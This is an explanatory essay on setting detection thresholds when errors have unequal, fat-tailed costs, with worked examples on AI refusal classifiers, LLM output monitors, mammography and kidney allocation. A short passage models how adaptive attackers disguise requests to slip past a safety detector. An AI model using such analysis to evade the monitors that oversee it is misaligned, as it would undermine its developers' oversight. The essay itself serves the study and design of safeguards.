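# Asymmetric-cost detection thresholds under fat-tailed catastrophic risk

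## What a detection threshold is and the two ways it can fail

A detection threshold is the level of evidence at which a detector raises an alarm. The detector, which may be a smoke alarm, a blood test, a person watching a screen or a piece of software, turns uncertain evidence into one of two outputs, alarm or silence. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of an airport baggage screener. An X-ray image rarely settles whether a suitcase holds a weapon, so the screener needs a level of suspicion above which the bag is searched. If that level is low, staff search many harmless bags and annoy many passengers, but if it is high, a bomb may get onto the plane.

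A needless search takes a few minutes and a missed bomb can kill hundreds of people, so most people would accept a great many searches for each bomb found. But there must be some limit, since airports don't unpack every bag by hand. How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one catastrophe, and does the same answer hold when the detector protects an AI system?

AI developers already run such detectors. A refusal trigger is a rule or classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) that stops an AI model from answering a request, such as one about making a chemical weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the AI company Anthropic built for its Claude models. A stop trigger is a rule or monitor that halts an AI system, a training run, a model release, or a single action by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with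 tools such as a web browser). *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a smaller, similar mechanism, a monitor that scores a language model's output as the model writes and whose alarm can cut the output off or call in a human reviewer.

The mathematics is much older and comes from radar. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) worked out how an observer should decide whether a fluctuating voltage is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Spike Tanner, John Swets and David Green, at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, turned this work into a theory of how people detect faint sounds and other stimuli (Acoustics Today, 2021). The Association for Psychological Science's award profile *John Swets* credits radar experts of the Second World War with the original idea.

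### Four outcomes and the rates that describe them

The danger is either there or not, and the detector either raises the alarm or stays silent, which makes four outcomes.

| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Hit | Miss |
| No danger | False alarm | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm, and the miss rate is the share that don't. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm. People often confuse it with the share of alarms that are false, which can be very different. The share of alarms that are real is called precision, and it depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are dangerous.

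The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from memory research. A participant studies 25 faces, then sees them again mixed with 25 new ones and says "old" or "new" to each. An "old" response counts as the alarm. Participant A says "old" to 21 of the old faces and 4 of the new ones, for a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. Participant B has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. A averages 84% correct and B averages 74%, but it is wrong, or at least unsupported by these scores, to conclude that A has the better memory.

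### Moving the threshold and improving the detector

Signal detection theory treats the evidence in each case as a single number, which is higher when danger is more likely. In the standard version that Landy sets out, the numbers for harmless cases follow a bell curve with a low average, and the numbers for dangerous cases follow an equally wide bell curve with a higher average. The threshold is a cutoff, and every case above it sets off the alarm. Because the two curves overlap, no threshold separates the dangerous cases from the harmless ones perfectly. Lowering the threshold flags more dangerous cases but also more harmless ones.

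The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, measures how well the detector can tell the cases apart. Its name is d′ ("d prime"), and it follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For participant A, this gives 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2. For participant B, it gives 2.05 − 0, also about 2. Their memories are equally good, but B is willing to say "old" on weaker evidence.

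The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the detector never raises an alarm, and climbs to the top right, where the threshold is so low that it always does. A detector that does no better than chance produces a straight diagonal between those corners, while a useful one produces a curve that bows towards the top left, where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero. A and B are at different points on the same curve.

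It helps to follow that curve down to the low false-alarm rates that a busy system needs. On the standard model with d′ = 2, a false-alarm rate of 50% buys a hit rate of about 98%, and 16% buys 84%. At 2.3% the hit rate is down to 50%, and at 0.05% it is roughly 10%. A common summary of an ROC curve is the area beneath it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For this curve the area is 0.92 out of a possible 1, which sounds respectable for a detector that misses nine dangers in ten at the false-alarm rate in question. To combine a 99% hit rate with a 0.05% false-alarm rate, the same model requires a d′ of about 5.6. (The exact figures lean on the far ends of the bell curves, where real scores may well depart from the model.)

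Changing the threshold only moves a detector along its curve. Improving the curve takes better evidence or better use of it. Schirmer and colleagues had a language model solve mathematics problems step by step and tested two ways to detect wrong solutions: the model's own confidence in each word, which takes almost no extra computation to collect, and the score of a separate model trained to check reasoning. With the tolerated false-alarm rate near 30%, monitors using the separate checker caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while those using the model's own confidence caught around half.

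It can be harder to tell a better detector from a shifted threshold in deployed systems. Cunningham and colleagues report, for each version of their classifier, the share of user traffic it refused and the number of serious weaknesses testers found per thousand attempts to break it. These are rough substitutes for the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. The previous generation refused 0.073% of traffic and had 0.019 weaknesses per thousand attempts; the newest refused 0.050% and had 0.005. Shifting the threshold cannot lower both numbers, so the newer classifier looks like the better detector. The evidence is limited, though, because testers found few weaknesses in either system: 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the old one, and one in about 198,000 attempts on the new one. At the old rate, they would have expected to find three or four in the new system.

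An intermediate version, which judged each answer together with the question that prompted it, complicates the picture. It refused 0.038% of traffic and had 0.009 weaknesses per thousand attempts. Compared with that version, the newest refuses a little more and lets a little less through, which is also what would happen if someone had taken the same detector and lowered its threshold. (The newest is far cheaper to run, and that is a real gain whichever way one reads the error rates.)

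### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Half the faces in the memory test were old, a base rate of 50%, and 21 of participant A's 25 alarms were real, a precision of 84%. Dangerous requests to an AI model are presumably far rarer. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, that rarity would lower precision by more than many people expect until they count the cases.

Suppose a model receives ten million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Its refusal trigger has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. The base rate and hit rate are invented. The 0.05% is the share of live queries that Cunningham and colleagues' newest classifier flagged in December 2025, including both true and false flags. The trigger catches 99 of the 100 dangerous requests. It also wrongly flags 0.05% of the other 9,999,900, or about 5,000. Only about 1 in 51 of the roughly 5,100 alarms is therefore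 real.

In general, with base rate b, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f,

precision = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the alarm, the odds that a given request is dangerous are 1 to 99,999. The alarm multiplies them by h/f, which here is 0.99/0.0005 = 1,980, raising them to about 1 to 50. The alarm is very strong evidence of danger, but the request is still probably harmless because dangerous requests are so rare.

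Some changes to the example help far more than others:

| Case | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 99 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Hit rate raised to 100% | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.005% | 99 | 500 | 17% |
| Dangerous requests 100 times as common | 9,900 | 4,995 | 66% |

Raising the hit rate to 100% barely improves precision. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps considerably, but for even half the alarms to be real, it would have to fall to about the base rate, or one false alarm per 100,000 harmless requests. The last row shows the same detector and threshold applied to requests with a higher base rate of attacks. Precision measured in one setting therefore doesn't carry over to another, and a test set with a high proportion of attacks will make any detector's alarms look more reliable than they will be in use.

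Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The trigger in the example makes 5,001 mistakes in ten million requests, so it is right 99.95% of the time. A trigger that never fires makes 100 mistakes and is right 99.999% of the time. By this measure it would be better to turn the detector off, because a missed weapons request and a refused homework question each count as one mistake. Whether 50 false alarms per correct alarm is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

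### How false alarms add up over repeated checks

So far each case has met the detector once. An AI agent at work on a long task may meet it at every step, and one alarm may be enough to stop the whole job. If each check of a harmless run has a false-alarm rate f, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each check has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a harmless run has a 4.9% chance of at least one after 100 checks and a 39% chance after 1,000. After about 1,400 checks, a false alarm is more likely than not. A rate that seems negligible for a single question would therefore interrupt a large share of long jobs.

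The assumption that checks are independent is often doubtful. If a harmless run looks suspicious at one step because it deals with the chemistry of pesticides, it will probably look suspicious at the next step for the same reason. False alarms then bunch together in a few runs. For 100 checks, each with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run is between 0.05%, if the checks always give the same result, and 5%. Bunching makes the average run less likely to be interrupted, but people who work on subjects like pesticides are interrupted more often than others.

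One remedy is to define the false-alarm rate over the whole run. Schirmer and colleagues count a harmless run as a false alarm if the monitor goes off at any step, and they choose the threshold on past runs so that the share of harmless runs with a false alarm stays below a set limit. In their comparison of evidence sources, the limits ranged from 5% to 50% of harmless runs, far above 0.05%. A tighter limit over the same number of steps requires a higher threshold at each step, so the monitor catches fewer dangers at each step. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because a danger that persists gives the monitor several chances to catch it. If the checks were independent, a monitor that catches only half the dangers at any one step would catch 97% of those that last five steps.

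Another remedy is to pool the evidence before comparing it with the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier includes a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity and scores every token (a word or piece of a word). One stray high score could get a harmless answer flagged, so they trained the probe on the average of 16 successive scores, and in use it keeps a running average.

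### Fat-tailed losses

Misses can differ greatly in the harm they do, which the discussion so far has ignored. A missed danger may do almost no harm, or it may do more harm than all the earlier ones combined. Some kinds of loss are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur often enough to dominate the average.

Heights are the opposite case. If someone 2.7 metres tall, about as tall as anyone on record, joins a thousand adults in a hall, the average height rises by roughly a millimetre. If each of the thousand owns $100,000 and the newcomer owns $100 billion, the average fortune rises from $100,000 to about $100 million, and almost all the wealth in the hall belongs to the newcomer. The results differ because extreme heights become rare much faster than extreme fortunes. Past a certain point, each extra ten centimetres of height is much harder to find than the last ten, until there is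 nobody left. Among large fortunes, each doubling cuts the number of owners by roughly the same factor, so there is always a fair chance of someone far richer than anyone in the hall so far.

A few dozen past misses are enough to estimate the harm from the next missed danger if harms are distributed like people's heights, which cluster around the average. But if harms are distributed like wealth, where a few extreme cases make up much of the total, the estimate may be far too low until one of them has occurred.

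## How the costs of the two errors set the threshold

Suppose for now that someone has a fair estimate of the average harm from a missed danger. The costs of the two errors then set the threshold.

Let F be the cost of a false alarm compared with correct silence, such as the minutes a needless bag search takes. Let M be the extra cost of missing a danger compared with catching it, since a danger that sets off the alarm may still do some damage. The cost ratio is M/F. Let p be the probability that this case is dangerous, given the evidence.

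An alarm is a mistake only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Silence is a mistake only if there is danger, so its expected cost is pM. The alarm is the cheaper choice when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives it the same way and credits the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If the two errors cost the same, the break-even probability is 50%. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, it is 10%, and at M = 1,000F it is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The threshold changes when the costs differ from case to case, so a question about nerve agents should have a lower threshold than a question about picking locks.

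M covers only the harm that the alarm would have averted, so it is easy to overstate. Suppose a danger does 1,000F of damage if nobody intervenes. If the alarm prevents all of it, M is 1,000F and the break-even probability is 0.1%. If the alarm comes late and prevents a fifth of it, M is 200F and the break-even probability rises to 0.5%. An alarm that prevents nothing isn't worth raising at any probability below certainty, however terrible the danger. For a refusal trigger, M excludes any harm the requester could have done anyway with a textbook or another model.

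### What the base rate does to the threshold

The rule uses the probability of danger after the detector has seen the evidence. Often it is more convenient to state the threshold in terms of the evidence itself. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more often it turns up in dangerous cases than in harmless ones. It multiplies the odds of danger just as the ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate did for an alarm, so with base rate b the rule becomes: raise the alarm when

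likelihood ratio > (F/M) × (1 − b)/b

With a base rate of 1% and M = 1,000F, the right-hand side is 99/1,000, or about 0.1. The detector should therefore sound the alarm even on evidence that is nine times as likely in a harmless case as in a dangerous one. This is because a case with no evidence at all has a 1% chance of danger, already ten times the break-even probability. The alarm is thus the default, and the detector is used to pick out cases safe enough to leave alone.

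Rarity, by contrast, raises the threshold. In the earlier example of ten million requests to an AI model, one request in 100,000 was dangerous. At the same cost ratio, evidence would meet the threshold only if it were about 100 times as likely to appear in a dangerous request as in a harmless one.

The rule also partly determines whether the 50 or so false alarms for each real one in that example are acceptable. If a miss costs more than 50 times as much as a false alarm, the trigger is better than no trigger. The threshold may still be wrong, because the break-even probability applies to the weakest alarm worth raising, while 1 in 51 is an average over all alarms. The weakest tenth of them might contain one real danger in 5,000. At M = 1,000F, those alarms cost more than they save, so the developer should raise the threshold to exclude them, even though the alarms as a whole save far more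 than they cost.

### A worked example with two bell curves

Take the standard bell-curve model again and measure each score in standard deviations from the average harmless case, so that the average dangerous case scores d′. The likelihood ratio at a score x is then exp(d′x − d′²/2), and setting it equal to the required ratio gives the best cutoff:

x = d′/2 + ln(required ratio)/d′

With the base rate still at 1% and M at 1,000F, the cutoff for a detector with d′ = 2 is 1 − 2.31/2, or about −0.16, slightly below the average score of harmless cases. The detector flags 56% of harmless cases and 98.4% of dangerous ones. The expected cost per case is 0.99 × 0.56F for false alarms plus 0.01 × 0.0155 × 1,000F for misses, which comes to 0.71F.

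| Policy | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarm | 0% | 0% | 10F |
| d′ = 2, cutoff with the fewest errors | 0.05% | 10% | 9.03F |
| d′ = 2, cutoff midway between the curves | 16% | 84% | 1.74F |
| Always alarm | 100% | 100% | 0.99F |
| d′ = 2, best cutoff | 56% | 98.4% | 0.71F |
| d′ = 4, best cutoff | 7.8% | 99.5% | 0.13F |

A decent detector with its cutoff midway between the curves does worse here than an alarm that always sounds. Tuning the same detector to minimize errors is even worse, reducing the cost by only a tenth compared with having no detector.

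Raising d′ to 4 reduces both kinds of error at once, which no change of threshold could do for the weaker detector. Moving the weaker detector's threshold far enough to reach a 99.5% hit rate would raise its false-alarm rate to 72%. The cost would rise to 0.76F, because the threshold was already optimal.

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is a poor guide to the threshold. The two detectors have the same error costs, so an alarm that just meets the threshold has a 0.1% chance of being real with either one. But of all alarms, 1.7% are real with the weaker detector and 11% with the sharper one.

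As misses get costlier, a weak detector loses its value. At M = 10,000F, the detector with d′ = 2 should flag 90% of harmless cases, and its cost of 0.94F a case is barely lower than that of always raising the alarm. The detector with d′ = 4 still brings the cost down to 0.28F. In *Removable Defects*, Qian (2026) generalizes the point to a system that can act on a task or hand it over. At a fixed miss rate, the expected loss from misses grows in proportion to the loss from each miss, so the miss rate must fall in the same proportion unless something else caps the damage. Qian argues that this is feasible because the amount of evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the loss. That follows if each new piece of evidence is independent of the last, but independence is often doubtful, as with repeated checks on an AI agent.

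### Deferring as a third option

Many detectors can do something between sounding the alarm and staying silent, such as asking a person to look. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) gives the general method of listing the possible actions, including abstaining, and taking the one with the lowest expected cost. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the case of abstaining, known as Chow's reject option, in papers published in 1957 and 1970.

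Suppose a review costs c and always finds the right answer. Review is cheaper than silence when c < pM, and cheaper than an alarm when c < (1 − p)F. So the detector should defer whenever

c/M < p < 1 − c/F

With M = 1,000F and a review that costs a tenth of a false alarm, the review band runs from 0.01% to 90%. Cases between 0.1% and 90%, which used to set off the alarm, now go to a reviewer, as do cases between 0.01% and 0.1%, which the detector used to let pass. A low-cost review therefore lets the system examine more cases with less disruption. If a review costs nearly as much as a false alarm, the band disappears and the original rule applies again.

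Reviewers also miss some dangers, which matters a great deal at this cost ratio. If the reviewer misses 1% of the dangers passed to them, each deferred case carries an extra expected cost of 0.01 × p × 1,000F, and the top of the band drops from 90% to about 8%. Above that, sounding the alarm is better than deferring to the reviewer. A tired reviewer with a long queue would miss more dangers, which would narrow the band further.

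Some systems instead defer because the probability itself is uncertain. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) studied kidneys from deceased donors, which American organ organisations offer to patients in a fixed order. Some kidneys spoil before anyone accepts them. Offering a kidney out of order may save it but is unfair to the patients who are skipped. They set the cost of skipping patients needlessly at half the cost of leaving a hard-to-place kidney on the ordinary list, so the break-even probability that a kidney is hard to place is one third. Their system computes a range for each probability and decides only if the whole range falls on one side of the break-even point. On 21,574 test kidneys, it decided 93.5% of cases and deferred 6.5%.

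Unlike Chow's rule, that rule does not account for the cost of a review. A wide range that crosses the break-even point is a good reason for a review only if the review will narrow the range. The study used a more complex statistical model in place of the reviewer, with no new evidence about the kidney, so how much a surgeon's judgement would add is still unknown.

### Capping one error when nobody can price the other

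Sometimes nobody will put a number on how bad a miss is. A common alternative is to fix one error rate and minimize the other. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, among all detectors that use the same evidence and keep the false-alarm rate within a given cap, a likelihood-ratio test has the highest hit rate. The rule is therefore still a likelihood-ratio test, and only the method of choosing the cutoff changes. The monitor that Schirmer and colleagues tuned to keep false alarms below a set share of harmless runs uses this kind of cap.

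A cap on false alarms can be set without stating a cost ratio, but it still implies one. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) makes a similar point about classifiers trained without stated costs, whose chosen weights correspond to an "equivalent" cost. In the bell-curve example, a 5% cap puts the cutoff at 1.64. That is the best cutoff for the detector with d′ = 2 if a miss costs 27 times as much as a false alarm, and for the detector with d′ = 4 if a miss costs 410 times as much. Applying the same cap to both detectors therefore implies two costs for the same catastrophe, differing by a factor of 15. If a miss really costs 1,000F, the weaker detector under this cap costs 3.66F a case, nearly four times as much as always raising the alarm.

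Capping the miss rate instead seems more natural for catastrophes, but such a cap is hard to verify because dangerous cases are much scarcer than harmless ones. Being 95% sure that a detector misses fewer than 1% of dangers requires testing it on about 300 known dangers with no misses. Qian notes that a system that works well stops producing examples of catastrophe, so they have to come from history, simulation or other people's failures. Those examples may not resemble the next real danger.

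### Two meanings of "conservative"

A threshold is conservative, in the sense used here, if it is set lower than the estimated costs and probabilities call for, which requires a reason beyond those estimates. People also call a threshold conservative when it is low only because a miss costs far more than a false alarm. A detector that raises the alarm at 0.1% when M = 1,000F is low in this second sense, but it is at the break-even point and no more cautious than the costs require.

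Lowering the threshold to be safe can also add more false alarms than the avoided misses justify. Suppose the owner of the d′ = 2 detector lowers it from 0.1% to 0.01%. In 10,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous, false alarms rise from about 5,560 to 8,950, while misses fall from about 1.6 to almost none. Each extra danger caught adds about 2,250 false alarms, although the owner estimates that one miss is only as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Three common reasons for accepting the extra false alarms are doubts about the probabilities, adversaries, and a special aversion to extreme losses.

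#### Probabilities that are wrong

The break-even rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that among cases given a 1% chance of danger, about one in a hundred is dangerous. As *To do or not to do* (2021) notes, a score that only ranks cases from safest to most dangerous isn't enough. For a poorly calibrated classifier, *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) suggests either tuning the threshold directly or correcting the probabilities before applying the rule.

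Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tried the second remedy on a public network traffic dataset, with simulated security analysts who either escalated or closed each alert. The assumed cost of a missed attack was ten times that of a false alarm, which gives a break-even probability of 9.1%. With raw probabilities and a 50% threshold, one classifier missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms. With corrected probabilities and the 9.1% threshold, it missed 77 attacks and raised 18,007 false alarms.

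Unequal costs can't explain all of the improvement. If the raw probabilities had been correct, a 50% threshold would have given the fewest total errors possible from the same scores. The 9.1% setting more than halved the total, from 39,434 to 18,084, so the raw probabilities must have been badly off. Chowdhury and Tanvir also added a safety margin that escalates any alert with a corrected probability between 45% and 55% because it is too uncertain to close. These alerts are already above the 9.1% threshold, so the margin never changes a decision. It seems to be left over from treating 50% as the point of greatest uncertainty.

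Uncertainty about the errors in the probabilities is a good reason to leave a margin by setting the threshold below the break-even point. Suppose the stated odds from the d′ = 2 detector are equally likely to be ten times too low or ten times too high. With the threshold at the break-even point, the cost is 1.73F a case if the odds are too low, because there are many misses, and 0.90F if they are too high, because there are many needless alarms. The average is 1.32F. Lowering the threshold tenfold reduces the average to 0.85F, because too many alarms cost less than too many misses.

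Learning which way the probabilities are wrong would reduce the cost to 0.71F, so correcting them is still better than using the margin. But this correction may not be possible at very low thresholds. Of 10,000 cases with a true 0.1% chance of danger, about ten will be dangerous, give or take three, and someone has to examine all 10,000 to find them.

#### Adversaries who adapt

The derivation assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector, but people who want to get a bomb or a weapons question past it will try to look harmless. If they learn to lower their scores by one standard deviation, the d′ = 2 detector's hit rate at the old cutoff falls from 98.4% to 88%, and the cost rises from 0.71F to 1.79F. Lowering the threshold reduces the cost to 0.98F, but only by flagging 97% of harmless cases. This hides the fact that the detector has become nearly useless, since always alarming has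 almost the same cost.

Qian proves an extreme version, in which the detector can't distinguish some dangerous tasks from some harmless ones. Whatever the threshold, it lets through the same share of both, so its ROC curve on those tasks is the diagonal. Evidence that attackers can't easily disguise can help the detector tell them apart.

Repeated attacks are a better reason for a margin. If each attempt had an independent chance of slipping through, an attacker would need about 64 attempts on average at the 0.1% threshold and about 2,100 at the 0.01% threshold. The lower threshold produces 61% more false alarms but gives defenders 33 times as many attempts in which to notice a pattern and close the account. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true gain is probably smaller. If defenders don't act in that time, the margin only delays the attacker's success.

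#### Aversion to extreme losses

A 1% chance of losing $100 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 million, but a firm that would go bankrupt after the larger loss may reasonably consider the 1% chance worse. A common measure of this risk is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst few per cent of scenarios, and a firm can choose its threshold to minimise CVaR.

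*Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) works out how this changes a classifier's threshold. The break-even rule is still F/(F + M), but F and M are averages over the worst scenarios, say the worst 5%, instead of all scenarios.

They applied it to a model of an AI system that reads 50,000 screening mammograms a year, where 0.8% of the women have cancer. The model includes only costs to the firm and its client, which are about $1,200 to follow up each false alarm and malpractice payments for the 2% of missed cancers that lead to a paid claim. Across 1,000 simulated scenarios, a miss costs on average 10 times as much as a false alarm, but 82 times as much in the worst 5%.

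| Threshold chosen for | Break-even probability | Examinations flagged | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 50% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Lowest expected loss | 9% | 0.8% | 16% |
| Lowest CVaR | 1.2% | 15.9% | 67% |

In the worst 5% of scenarios, the firm's average annual loss is $22 million with the CVaR threshold and about $33 million with the expected-loss threshold. But across all scenarios, the expected annual loss is $10.9 million with the CVaR threshold, against roughly $4.5 million with the expected-loss threshold, going by the error rates and costs that Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki report. They estimate that if an insurer forced a firm to switch from the expected-loss threshold to the CVaR threshold, the firm would be worse off, even after counting the benefits of the insurance.

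Medically, the lower threshold looks far better. It finds about 205 more cancers a year and raises about 7,300 more false alarms, or about 36 for each extra cancer found, which few people would refuse. It looks poor in the firm's accounts only because M there is the average malpractice payment, which leaves out the harm a late diagnosis does to the patient. The aversion to extreme losses partly compensates for setting M too low, and correcting M would be more direct.

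This aversion doesn't always justify more alarms, either. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki show that the threshold stays the same if the costs of false alarms and misses rise together, so that their ratio is the same in every scenario. The threshold can even rise as the decision-maker grows more cautious, as it may in their example of a hospital short of supplies, where false alarms are the ruinous error. If the hospital's worst scenarios are instead epidemics, in which missed cases infect other people, a lower threshold is right.

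### Counting the same tail twice

The most common mistake with margins is to count an extreme loss twice, first in setting M and again to justify going below the break-even point. Suppose 99% of missed dangers cost 10F each and the other 1% cost 99,000F. The average is about 1,000F, and nearly all of it comes from the rare catastrophes, so a threshold of 0.1% already counts them in full. Lowering the threshold to 0.01% for safety, on the grounds that one miss in a hundred is a catastrophe, counts them a second time.

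In the mammography model, the worst scenarios raise the cost ratio from 10 to 82, a factor of 8.2. Multiplying by 8.2 again to allow for extreme losses would count those scenarios twice and lower the break-even probability from 1.2% to 0.15%. Under the bell-curve model that Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki used for screening, the system would then flag about two thirds of all examinations instead of 16%. Each additional cancer found would take over 200 more false alarms, while even the worst-case ratio justifies only 82.

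A firm that cares about extreme losses can use tail-weighted costs instead of average ones, as the CVaR rule does, but it shouldn't then add a margin for the same losses. Doubts about calibration and worries about adversaries concern p and the detector's hit rate rather than the harm from a miss. They can therefore justify a margin even when M already includes every catastrophe, if there is evidence for them and somebody keeps track of the total margin. If three teams each cut the threshold to a third, one in the classifier, one in the policy and one at the final review, a break-even probability of 0.1% falls below 0.004%. The firm is then acting on a cost ratio of 27,000 without anyone having chosen it.

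## What fat-tailed losses do to the threshold

The break-even rule requires the average harm from a missed danger, and the examples so far have assumed a value for it. When losses are fat-tailed, that average can depend almost entirely on events nobody has seen yet, and in some models it is infinite.

The simplest model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution. Suppose every missed danger costs at least 100F, where F is still the cost of a false alarm, and that an alarm would have averted all of it. The chance that the loss exceeds some amount x is

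(100F/x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index. A loss above 2x is one-eighth as likely as a loss above x when α is 3, and half as likely when α is 1. If α is above 1, the average loss is 100F × α/(α − 1). The last two columns of the table give the results if no loss can exceed 100 million F.

| Tail index | Average loss | Break-even probability | Average loss with cap | Break-even with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
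| 3 | 150F | 0.66% | 150F | 0.66% |
| 1.5 | 300F | 0.33% | 300F | 0.33% |
| 1.1 | 1,100F | 0.09% | 824F | 0.12% |
| 1 | infinite | 0 | 1,382F | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | infinite | 0 | 100,000F | 0.001% |

The average loss is infinite at an index of 1, which can be seen by sorting losses into bands, from 100F to 200F, from 200F to 400F and so on. Each band is half as likely as the one before, but its losses are twice as large, so every band adds the same 69F to the average. Because there are infinitely many bands, the average is infinite and the break-even probability is zero. The detector should then raise the alarm whenever danger is possible, so its alarms no longer separate likely dangers from unlikely ones.

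*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) describes infinite average losses as common in finance and insurance. Nobody has a comparable record of losses for AI. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, derives Pareto-like losses from a toy model of a system that jumps to a new state once it passes a critical point, but no data support the model.

### How much depends on the cap

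Real losses have an upper limit, and capping them makes every average in the table finite. At an index of 1, the range from 100F to 100 million F contains about 20 doublings, and each adds 69F to the average, for a total of roughly 1,400F. At an index of 0.5, each doubling adds about 1.4 times as much as the one below it, so the top few account for most of the average. Half of the 100,000F average comes from the worst one in a thousand missed dangers.

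Raising the cap a hundredfold, to 10 billion F, increases the average by a third, to about 1,800F, when the index is 1. When the index is 0.5, the average rises tenfold, to 1 million F. The detector's owner can't work out the right cap from past losses, which show only that it is no lower than the worst loss so far.

In the earlier example, a refusal trigger faces one dangerous request in 100,000. At an index of 0.5 with the lower cap, the break-even probability equals this base rate, so a request with no evidence either way is at the threshold. With the higher cap, the trigger should block every request unless the evidence is at least ten times as likely to come from a harmless one. At an index of 1, under either cap, it should block only requests whose evidence is 50 to 70 times as likely to come from a dangerous one.

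### The case for a threshold near zero

An owner who doesn't know the tail index can still work out which mistake would cost more. With the same detector (d′ = 2), base rate (1%) and cap (100 million F), suppose the index is either 1 or 0.5. If the owner sets the threshold for an index of 1 and the index is actually 0.5, the expected cost is 10.8F a case, compared with 0.99F at the right threshold. The opposite mistake costs 0.98F instead of 0.76F. Setting the threshold too low never costs more than F a case, the cost of an alarm that always sounds, but setting it too high can cost far more. The lower of these two thresholds has the lower expected cost if there is at least a 3% chance that the index is 0.5.

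The argument for a lower threshold is weaker when danger is rare, because there are more harmless cases to disrupt for each dangerous one. At a base rate of one in 100,000, the lower threshold is the better choice only if the chance of the fatter tail is at least about 21%.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, go further and reject weighing costs for one class of danger. They argue that nobody should take an action suspected of causing severe harm to the public unless its proponents can show with near-certainty that it is safe. They restrict this rule to ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, such as the extinction of a species. The harm must also be systemic, meaning that it spreads through connected systems.

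They argue that risks of ruin accumulate. A one in 10,000 chance of ruin may look reasonable if taken once, but the same reasoning would justify each further risk of that size, and after about 6,900 of them, ruin is more likely than not. They also treat the harm as infinite because ruin is permanent, so any non-zero probability of it outweighs every finite benefit. They add that evidence can't settle the matter in time, because clear evidence of ruin comes only after it has happened.

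The argument from repetition doesn't need infinite harm, and it is more useful for setting a threshold. If a society wants to keep the total chance of ruin below 1% over a million decisions, each decision can carry a risk of at most about one in 100 million, which is very low but not zero. The argument assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If the first risk were one in 10,000 and people learned enough from each exposure to halve the next, the total would never exceed two in 10,000. Taleb, Read and colleagues would reply that surviving teaches people little about a danger that gives no warning.

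*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the world is fat-tailed. The fat tail comes from uncertainty about the distribution. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve, but scientists have to estimate the curve's width from about 30 observations. Once they allow for error in that estimate, their forecast has a power-law tail, and a result six standard deviations out becomes several hundred times as likely as under the bell curve alone. More data would make this tail thinner but never remove it.

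If harm also grows exponentially with the size of the shock, the expected loss is infinite no matter how many observations the scientists have. This is the core of Weitzman's dismal theorem. In the 2009 version, Weitzman concludes that such uncertainty can easily outweigh the effects of discounting (giving future harms less weight), which had dominated the economics of climate change. The same reasoning applies to anyone who estimates the harm from a missed danger using a few dozen incidents.

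### Finite losses and finite futures

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepts in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of distribution is important, but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010) relates these conditions to the structure of the uncertainty and society's aversion to risk. The theorem requires both a fat tail and a harm that grows without limit as people approach losing everything. If survival has a large but finite value, the expected loss is also finite.

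Weitzman (2011) responded to technical criticisms by emphasizing the basic ideas over the particular mathematics. This seems fair. Bounding the loss rules out the infinite result, but the Pareto example shows that a finite answer can still depend almost entirely on where the bound is.

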